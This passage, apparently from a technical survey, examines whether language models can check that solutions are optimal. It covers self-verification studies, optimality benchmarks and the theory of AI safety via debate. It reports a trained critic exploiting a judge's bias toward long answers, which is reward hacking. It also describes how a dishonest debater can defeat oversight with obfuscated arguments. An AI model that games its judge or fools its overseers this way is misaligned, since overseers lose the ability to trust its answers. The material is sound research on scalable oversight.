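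Song and colleagues applied this measure to several families of language models, sampling 128 answers to each question. On grade-school math questions, using the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) to filter answers from the smallest (half a billion) raised accuracy by 21.6 points. Using the largest model to filter its own answers raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, and using the smallest to filter the largest model's answers lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This is evidence against the idea that weak models can supervise strong ones, at least when they are simply asked to score each answer.

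The gap also varied with the task. On trivia questions it stayed below 1 point for every size of Qwen-2, probably because a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to give it. Judging optimality without a certificate may be similar, since knowing that nothing beats A+D takes much the same work as finding the best packing. A task that is easy to check in the sense of complexity theory can also be too hard for a particular model to check. Completed sudokus are easy to check in that sense, but on 4×4 grids the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking. The largest solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points.

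Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the distance between the producer's average score and the best possible score. In the babysitting example, this is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, or about 17%. The best possible score is 1 when answers are either right or wrong. If the score were the value of a packing, computing the relative gap would require knowing the value of the best packing, which is what an optimality check is meant to determine.

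### Choosing the best of several outputs

Checkers are often used for best-of-n selection, which means generating n outputs and keeping the best. Suppose a model produces four packings for the four-item bag: A+B, B+C, B+D and A alone. A perfect checker rejects A+B as too heavy and picks B+C, the most valuable of the rest. It judges all four packings correctly but cannot pick the optimal one, A+D, because the model didn't produce it.

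Generating more outputs helps only if the model sometimes produces A+D, and correctness checks can't reveal when it never does. If a checker could judge optimality, it would reject all three packings that fit, and the user would know to keep searching. But building that checker requires a way to verify optimality, which is the original problem.

Choosing the highest-value output that passes a check can also make an imperfect checker much less reliable. Suppose one output in ten is the overweight packing A+B, and the checker misses the excess weight one time in five, independently each time. Any single output has a 2% chance of being an overweight packing that passes. Among 100 outputs, the chance that at least one such packing passes is 87%, and because A+B is worth 21, it is selected whenever it passes. Choosing by value therefore favors the checker's mistakes. In this example, a program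 that adds up the weights prevents the problem.

Training a model on the outputs it approves can make it less likely to produce rare good solutions. When Song and colleagues repeated this process, the improvement from filtering the model's outputs by its own judgments shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds. The model became more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to find one in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognize rare correct answers, so these disappeared from its output. In optimization, the best solution may be one of the rare ones.

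### How well models check correctness

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4 propose a solution, check it, and try again if the check failed, for up to 15 rounds. They used 100 problems of each of four types. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, the player colors the points on a diagram so that linked points have different colors. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that builds given towers of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same puzzles with unrelated names. For comparison, they also replaced GPT-4's check with a reliable program.

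| Task | One answer, no check | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports only right or wrong | Program checks up to 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

GPT-4's own checks made the results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected good solutions. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. It still judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but most of the plans were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 79.4%. Evaluations of a checker should therefore report the share of good solutions it accepts separately from the share of bad ones it rejects.

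The coloring task came close to testing whether GPT-4 could check optimality. Stechly and colleagues computed the smallest number of colors that would work and gave it in each prompt. GPT-4 only had to judge whether a coloring followed the rules with that many colors, not whether fewer would be enough.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are better. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length have improved markedly at planning but are still unreliable on larger and disguised problems.

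A broader study, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to produce solutions and to check them. The test set had 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems of reasoning in ordinary language. The checkers labeled each solution correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answer. They were better at recognizing correct solutions on easy problems, but their success at catching errors depended more on which model had made them. In math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

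Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest a reason. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model that misses a case early on may reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. A false argument for optimality could easily have this form, with one overlooked alternative and no other fault. Checkers also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when they cannot solve it. On hard math problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% as checkers became more capable, where guessing would score 50%. (This figure gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.)

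These experiments test only the checking of correctness. Zhou and colleagues mention that optimality is easy to check with a dual certificate, such as a set of prices that proves a bound, but their own tasks all have a reference answer to match.

### Correct plans that are not the best

Other tests have models produce solutions, which are then scored separately for correctness and optimality. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 business problems described in ordinary language, to solve without a solver. A program checked each solution against every requirement and counted a correct solution as optimal if its value was within 0.1% of the optimum, which the commercial solver Gurobi had proved. The table averages the six models' results on five of the ten kinds of problem.

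| Problem | Correct | Correct and optimal | Median distance of correct solutions from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave a correct solution to 65% of the problems and an optimal one to 30.5%. In facility location, the problem of choosing where to open depots and which customers each should serve, all 20 of its solutions met every requirement, but none was optimal. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models followed sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap depots and assigning customers to nearby ones, but missed the finer trade-offs.

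Tso and colleagues conclude that correctness is the main obstacle, since even the best model broke a requirement in more than a third of its solutions. For a user with a good checking program, suboptimal solutions may matter more. The program would catch the incorrect solutions but pass all the correct ones, and more than half of GPT-5.2-pro's correct solutions were not optimal. The user also cannot rely on the values the models report. Depending on the model, between 20 and 34 of the 200 reported values were wrong, and in one case GPT-5.2-pro reported 2.3 times the true value.

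The same pattern appears in travel planning. *COMPASS* (2025) found that agents built on commercial models met the stated requirements 70–90% of the time, but chose an option in the best few percent of those available about 20 percentage points less often, even when the user asked for the cheapest. Letting the agents write and run code narrowed the difference considerably.

Models can do very well when a problem splits into independent parts. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld puzzles whose shortest solution follows from a formula. Suppose three blocks have to form a tower. The bottom block is already in place but has three other blocks on top of it, the second is under two others, and the third is free. The five blocks in the way each have to move at least once, and so do the second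 and third blocks of the tower. Each move takes two actions, so every plan needs at least 14, and clearing the blocks and then stacking the tower takes exactly 14. Gemini found optimal plans for some puzzles with more than 100 target blocks, while a standard search method that guarantees optimal plans solved none of the test puzzles in the 60 seconds allowed.

When two target blocks shared a starting tower, which made the parts of the puzzle interdependent, Gemini still produced a valid plan about 58% of the time. But the share of puzzles it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans typically exceeded the optimum by 25–35%. Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini's successful plans in the simpler version stay exactly at the optimum, which is hard to reconcile with their figures of 58% valid and 21% optimal. They suggest that the model had learned the best strategy for independent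 towers and used a worse one elsewhere. Someone who had seen its results only on the simpler puzzles might have overestimated its ability to find optimal plans.

In all these tests, the optimum comes from a solver, a formula or a comparison with the other options. The checking program in *LexiCon* (2025), a set of planning problems, first simulates a plan to see whether it is valid, then marks it as optimal if its length equals a known minimum. ConstraintBench discards any problem that Gurobi cannot solve to proven optimality in the time allowed, so its scores exclude the problems where a user would most need another way to judge optimality.

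### The missing test

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested models by giving them correct solutions, asking whether each is optimal, and scoring their verdicts against known answers. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that uses language models to turn written problems into mathematical form, already includes a prompt with the question "Is this solution the optimal solution?" One of the prompt's criteria is "We cannot find a better solution", but failing to find a better solution does not prove that none exists.

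ConstraintBench contains the material for such an experiment. The six models produced 647 correct solutions, of which 205 were optimal by the 0.1% standard. A researcher could show all 647 to a model and ask it to pick out the optimal ones. Answering "not optimal" every time would score 68%, so the experiment would have to report both how often the model accepts suboptimal solutions and how often it rejects optimal ones. A model that rejects a solution should also have to supply a better one.

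The closest existing evidence comes from asking models whether a logical formula has any solution. This resembles judging optimality, because a solution is optimal when the problem of finding a better one has no solution. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) changed the appearance of some formulas without affecting the proof of the right answer. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 6.7%, while Llama 4 was almost always wrong on both versions. Llama 3.3 had apparently recognized a familiar pattern in the original formulas, so its perfect score was not evidence that it could rule out solutions. The experiment covered only these two models and small sets of formulas, and stronger models might do better.

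Models can also write proofs of optimality for others to check. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) tests this for algorithms that plan a robot's path. A language model first grades the proofs, then human researchers verify the results. People therefore still do the difficult checking, which supervisors of more capable AI systems would like to avoid.

In *LeanPlan* (2026), AI agents write heuristics for planning problems, which are formulas that estimate the remaining cost from any state to the goal. The agents also write a proof that the estimate is never too high, and Lean checks the proof. The search always extends the partial plan with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If it completes a plan of cost 14, every unfinished alternative has a total of at least 14, and since no estimate is too high, none of them can end up costing less than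 14. The plan is therefore optimal, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the agents' judgment.

Using one language model, the agents produced such heuristics and proofs for all 13 types of problem tested, and the resulting planner solved more tasks overall than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The planner handles only problems in which an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions. Each proof assumes that the tasks have certain features, which some test tasks lacked. The proofs don't check the program that reads in the tasks, the definitions that express planning in Lean, or Lean itself, so the guarantee also depends on these being correct.

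## Debate between unlimited debaters: when it finds the best answer

A model that checks a solution by itself may stop looking for a better one too early. Debate gives the search to a second AI system, which wins only by exposing a flaw or naming a better answer. A person judges the dispute. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

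### The game and the holiday example

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

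The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, in which copies of a model debate each other many times and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, a user can take Alice's answer without running a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a more cautious procedure, in which the user still runs the debate and trusts Alice's answer only if Bob finds no flaw in it.

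The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues say experiments must establish whether this is true in a given setting.

Their main example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. A judge who hears only this can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind.

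If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and switches to Hawaii, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues tested a similar rule on images of handwritten digits. An honest debater and a liar took turns revealing six pixels to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to. With six random pixels and no debate, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time.

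### Why two statements can be enough

If the judge can rank any two destinations, the opening answers settle the matter. Whenever Alice names a place that is not the best, Bob can name a better one and win. She can be sure of winning only if her choice x makes this statement true:

∀y: x is at least as good as y.

The claim that Alice can choose a best answer is "∃x ∀y: x is at least as good as y". Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and the judge checks that comparison.

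In the packing example, suppose Alice offers B+C and Bob answers with A+D. For each packing, the judge adds two weights and two values. Both packings weigh 10, but Alice's is worth 18 and Bob's is worth 19, so Bob wins. Of the 16 combinations Bob could have named, A+D is the only one that fits and beats B+C.

If Alice opens with A+D, Bob has no winning reply. A+B is worth more, but it weighs 11, so the judge rejects it. Bob could also repeat A+D, so the judge has to award ties to Alice. Otherwise, even the best packing would lose. With this rule, an opening wins against perfect play exactly when it is an optimal solution.

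The debate is short because the debaters do the searching, which leaves the judge only one comparison to make. A knockout tournament among a million destinations, with a judge who ranks two at a time, would need 20 rounds and almost a million comparisons.

If Alice offers A+D and Bob can only answer with B+C, comparing the two verifies only that A+D is "better than a named rival", the claim from the first section. It is evidence that A+D is optimal only if Bob would have named a better packing had one existed, so debate relies on Bob's search, whereas a certificate would have proved optimality.

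Three assumptions justify relying on it:

- Bob finds a better answer whenever one exists.
- The judge ranks any two answers correctly, after hearing further argument if necessary.
- Training brings the debaters to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither debater can do better by changing only its own.

### When Bob misses a better answer

Suppose both debaters never pack D, the habit described in the section on searching. Alice offers B+C, Bob finds nothing better, and Alice wins. The judge has made no mistake, but nothing in the exchange shows that A+D was available.

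Self-play makes shared blind spots like this likely, since Alice and Bob are usually the same model. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. But equal strength does not help if neither debater can find the best packing, and both may settle on an answer that a third system could beat.

Finding every better answer is also a very demanding requirement. Because deciding whether a better packing exists is NP-complete, no polynomial-time Bob can always meet it unless P = NP. The 2018 theory avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. With a limited Bob, the most that a debate can support is the claim that the answer is at least as good as anything Bob can find. ("Debate between limited debaters: what the theorems leave out" covers this case, including arguments whose errors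 neither debater can locate.)

### When the judge ranks answers wrongly

If a judge makes consistent mistakes, perfect play will still find the answer that judge prefers. Suppose the judge compares values but forgets the weight limit. Alice can then win by offering all four items, which are worth 37. Later statements in the debate are meant to correct such mistakes. Bob can point out that the four items weigh 20, which is over the limit, just as Alice pointed out the problem with the passport. A judge who checks the sum will then reject her packing.

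This works only if the judge listens to the correction. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. AI judges have biases too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both sides of debates about math problems. Alice solved a problem, and Bob criticized the solution before a weaker judge. In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limiting the criticisms to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors.

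A judge whose preferences run in a circle has no favorite answer. Suppose the judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Alaska. Whichever place Alice names, Bob can name one the judge prefers, so "∃x ∀y: x is at least as good as y" is false. If the debaters had to answer at the same time, their best strategy would be to pick one of the three at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and their answers would not help the judge decide where to go.

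A majority vote among several judges, which Irving and colleagues suggest might reduce bias, can produce circular preferences even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three places Alaska, Bali, Hawaii, another ranks them Bali, Hawaii, Alaska, and a third ranks them Hawaii, Alaska, Bali. Two of the three judges prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Alaska.

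*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges had circular preferences when comparing three models' responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo did in 4–8% of cases, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo in 21–23%. Both judges are old models, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites work from 2025 that also found circular preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular most often when the three models were about equally good. This is a problem for judging optimality, because the leading candidates are often close in quality. Circular preferences among worse answers do no harm if one answer beats them all.

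If the top answers beat one another in a circle, Bob could win nearly every debate in which he answers second. Whoever runs the debates could notice this pattern, but Bob would also win often if Alice were bad at finding answers. Even a careful judge cannot reliably rank some plans, as discussed in "Judging a plan whose value has no agreed measure".

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Even with a capable Bob and a faultless judge, Alice has to learn to offer the best answer. Suppose Bob finds A+D in one debate out of ten partway through training. Alice wins 90% of her debates if she offers B+C and all of them if she offers A+D, so she has only a weak incentive to switch. The incentive grows as Bob improves, but Bob practices beating Alice's answers only while she offers answers he can beat.

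Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges to optimal play. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, also states that there is no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements.

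Later theoretical work has studied this assumption but has not removed the need for it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) looks for efficient ways to reach an equilibrium in very large games, including debate. The guarantees in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) rely on training converging to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

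Some evidence from practice is encouraging. Kenton and colleagues matched each debater against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the training, they saw no clear improvement by either side and no clear cycling. But the debaters may have stopped improving well short of perfect play. The model's accuracy levelled off below what it reached when trained with rewards based on an answer key.

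In these debates, the judge decides only whether Alice's final answer is correct. The prompt for debates about computer programs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) forbids arguments about running time and memory, so a critic cannot win by presenting a faster program, the kind of move the two-statement argument requires. Neither experiment tests whether debate finds the best answer.

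### Longer debates and PSPACE

Some claims of optimality take more than two statements to settle. Suppose Alice claims that "x and (y or z)", the two-gate circuit from the section on short proofs, is the smallest that gives the required output. Bob offers "x and y", which has one gate. The judge may not be able to tell whether Bob's circuit is right for every input, but Alice can name an input on which it fails. If x and z are true and y is false, the output should be true, but Bob's circuit gives false. The judge only has to run the circuits on that one input.

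In the debate, each quantifier in Alice's ∀∃ claim becomes a move, with Bob choosing the smaller circuit and Alice choosing the input on which it fails. (If Alice's own circuit were wrong, Bob could win by naming an input on which it fails.)

Irving and colleagues extend this idea to longer debates by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H. Without debaters, H can answer the questions in P. If one debater supplies certificates, H can answer those in NP. Two moves of debate are enough for questions in Σ₂P, the class of ∃∀ claims, and each further move adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that some procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

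The proof uses a textbook theorem that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts.

Alice makes the choices marked ∃ and Bob makes those marked ∀. If the answer is "yes", Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is "no", Bob can win whatever Alice does. The idea is older than AI debate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace it to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers that make both kinds of choice.

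PSPACE contains optimality questions because a procedure can reuse its memory. To check whether a packing of 100 items is optimal, it can go through the roughly 10³⁰ combinations one at a time, storing only the current combination and the best value so far. This would take an extremely long time but very little memory. The smallest-circuit question is also in PSPACE because a procedure can try every smaller circuit on every input, reusing the same memory each time.

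A debate can reduce an enormous calculation to a single check, as Irving and colleagues illustrate with counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to the 11. Alice splits that range again, and after at most seven splits the dispute is about a single number. If she has claimed that 91 is prime, the judge can confirm that it is 7 × 13. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would need only about 100 splits. But Bob has to know which half contains the error at each split, and no known method of counting primes is fast enough for him to find out.

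Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only", since they do not expect any practical learning method to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes unlimited debaters and a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes. It also lets the designer tailor the judging procedure to each problem, whereas a real debate has to use the judges available. They conclude that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what the debaters can be trained to do, and that the limits could come entirely from the debaters' capacity and the training method.

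### Whether debaters would be as strong as other AI systems

Irving and colleagues also hope that, at equilibrium, debaters would be about as strong as AI systems trained without safety measures. If the debaters were weaker, a debate could end with an answer that neither debater could improve but such a system could.

The PSPACE theorem does not imply this, and Irving and colleagues give reasons for and against it. A model might need more capacity to debate well than to find the answer. OpenAI adds that debaters use more computation than models trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might outcompete debate. But looking for objections to an idea is a good way to think, so learning to debate might make a model better at finding answers.

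Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence from math problems, where training with debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and 77.3% for training with an answer key. Debate recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost by replacing the answer key with a weak judge, though it needed more training steps to reach its peak. The experiment doesn't show whether debaters would keep up with other systems at solving problems without answer keys or at finding optimal solutions.

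### How little the judge has to read

Debate also takes up the judge's time, and human judges are expensive. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured how many bits (0s and 1s) a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the right verdict. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which this number grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. The problems with such debates are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a class that also allows the procedure solving the problem a short piece of advice for each question length.

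The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose Alice and Bob have each named a packing, and a circuit with about a million gates could check the weights, add the values and determine the winner. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If the circuit would show that Bob wins but Alice's outputs show that she does, at least one of her outputs does not follow from that gate's inputs. Bob names the gate. The judge reads its number, which takes 20 bits, and then its output and two inputs, which take 3 more. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

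According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge needs to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, regardless of the question's complexity. That is roughly the minimum when every bit of the question matters. The upper limit they proved depends on the size of the judging circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, it would be about 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

The count leaves out the debaters' work. In this example, Bob first has to find a better packing if there is one, which with 100 items could mean searching about 10³⁰ combinations. Alice then has to write a million gate outputs. The judge reads the same 23 bits whether Bob searched every combination or stopped after a thousand, and can't tell from them which he did.

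Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the original debate framework could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem whether a judge could read so few bits in debates between limited debaters.

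## Debate between limited debaters: what the theorems leave out

Real debaters cannot search 10³⁰ packings, so a useful guarantee has to hold for an honest debater who can do only a limited amount of work, even against an opponent who may have done more. Researchers have proved several such guarantees since 2023. But most apply to questions whose answers have a proof that somebody could check, and the claim that no better solution exists often has no such proof.

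### Debating a solution that comes with a check

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this kind of debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the task is. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

One version of the protocol suits someone who has received a proposed solution. Everyone agrees in advance on a question x and a procedure M for checking solutions. M may require human judgment at some steps.

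1. Alice proposes a solution w.
2. She writes out every step of running M on x and w, ending with "accept".
3. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
4. The judge redoes only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Suppose M takes T steps and each question to a human is l symbols long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters need roughly T steps and the judge needs time proportional to l × log T. If some solution passes M, Alice can win by presenting it. If none does, whatever she writes must contain a false step, and Bob can find it by running M.

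In the packing example, suppose the question is whether some packing is worth at least 18. M adds the weights and compares the total with 10, then adds the values and compares that total with 18. If Alice offers A+B, she has to write a false line such as "6 + 5 = 10", and Bob points to it. If she offers B+C, every line is true and she wins. Even if Bob knows that A+D is worth 19, it doesn't help him, because M never compares her packing with another.

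The theorem therefore shows that w passes M, but not that w is the best solution, unless M requires a proof of optimality. M could require a packing together with a price per unit of weight, and accept only if the resulting bound, rounded down, equals the packing's value. Alice could then win with A+D and the price of 1.8, but no price would let her win with B+C. The debate would establish optimality only because the dual proof already does.

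Even with such a proof, the debaters can have a lot of work to do. The program that checked the tour through 85,900 cities ran for 568.9 hours. In a debate about its output, the judge would redo one step, but Bob might have to run the whole check to find which step to challenge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply the protocol to plans in ordinary language. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the published studies, justifies each part and carries it out. People may disagree about whether a study has a serious flaw, so Alice states the probability, such as ¾, that a person would say it does. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them say it has a serious flaw. The instructions are to check that each step of the plan is clearly correct and then to execute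 it. They don't include checking whether another plan would answer the question more reliably, so a mediocre plan with sound steps would pass.

This version needs a fixed number of judgments only if small shifts in human opinion have a limited effect on the result. If changing every judgment's probability by one percentage point can change the final probability by up to K points, the number of judgments grows with K². Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step, although a tighter analysis might show that far fewer are enough.

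The theorems cover only work that a person could, in principle, check by reading a complete written argument of polynomial length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about computations that have no such argument. If NP ≠ coNP, there is in general no such argument that a packing is optimal.

### An error that neither debater can find

In the original form of debate, Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob chooses which part to challenge, as in the dispute over the number of primes, so Alice doesn't have to write everything out. This works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this requirement with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument contains an error, but neither can feasibly locate it.

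The standard example concerns prime numbers. Let x be the product of two random 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it does not reveal a divisor, and no known method could find one in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into intervals and claims that each one contains no divisor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the intervals. Bob knows this, but he doesn't know which one. Whichever interval he picks, Alice splits it again. If she halves the range each time, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

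Alice's claim is also a claim of optimality. Suppose the task is to find the largest divisor of x other than x itself. The number 1 is a correct solution, and it is optimal exactly when x is prime. Claiming that an interval contains no factor of x then means claiming that it contains no better solution than 1. When x is composite, the Miller–Rabin test can prove that a better solution exists without giving any way to find it.

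Alice can defend any plan with an argument of the same form. To defend B+C, she can claim that no packing with A is worth more, and that no packing without A is worth more. The first claim is false because A+D is worth more. Bob can find this out with four items, but perhaps not with 100. He also usually has nothing like the Miller–Rabin test, so he may not even know that Alice's argument contains an error.

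According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. Doubly-efficient debate prevents them by making Alice write out every step. She can't write out 10³⁰⁰ divisions, so she can't use the argument about intervals. But this also stops an honest Alice from using short summaries, even when she could defend any part of them.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

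In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, again splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. In the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a debate proceeds as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question with "yes" or "no", and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
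2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and an agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the larger claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
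5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. After d splits, a human judgment replaces the random draw and settles the last subclaim.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so step 4 penalizes him for being inconsistent. If he says a claim is 90% likely and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply it is 50% likely, Alice can expect to gain by predicting the drop.

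Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and one of them is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and correctly says that the larger claim is certainly false. Alice can only choose a subclaim to challenge at random. If she bets that 90% is too low and a human settles the matter, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob defeats her argument without finding the error.

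Similarly, finding a bug by reading code is difficult, but a reviewer can often tell which parts of a program are likely to have one and can ask for tests before trusting those parts.

### Stability and the corrected theorem

An honest Alice needs more protection under these rules, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many subclaims at once. The theorem protects her only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

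A majority vote can be quite stable. If 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, about 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those 50 are chosen at random, each of the 200 has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is about 4. For an argument that needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q. If one of ten subclaims is chosen at random and made false, each has only a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion is always wrong.

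The protocol's 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. The revision uses marginal probabilities, which are not conditioned on the other answers. In the example of the ten subclaims, each has only a 10% chance of being false, but if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. This case meets a 10% limit on marginal probabilities but not on conditional ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the revised paper as coauthors.

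The corrected theorem has two parts. By the first, called completeness, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument has an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. By the second, called soundness, for any strategy Alice uses there is a Bob, somewhat larger than Alice, who limits her average payoff to

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

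Here η is an error that shrinks as Bob grows. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed at least 1/256, while an Alice who answers 80% of questions correctly gets at most 0.8/256 plus η. So Alice does better by answering accurately, provided that η is much smaller than 1/256.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is true, so the protocol tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, however many unstable ones exist. But soundness holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right result on any particular one.

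The proof also gives no practical way to train Bob. His finished strategy is small, but the proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody could obtain without exponential computing power. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists this among the gaps in the theory. It conjectures that exponential time is unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions that would allow a faster method.

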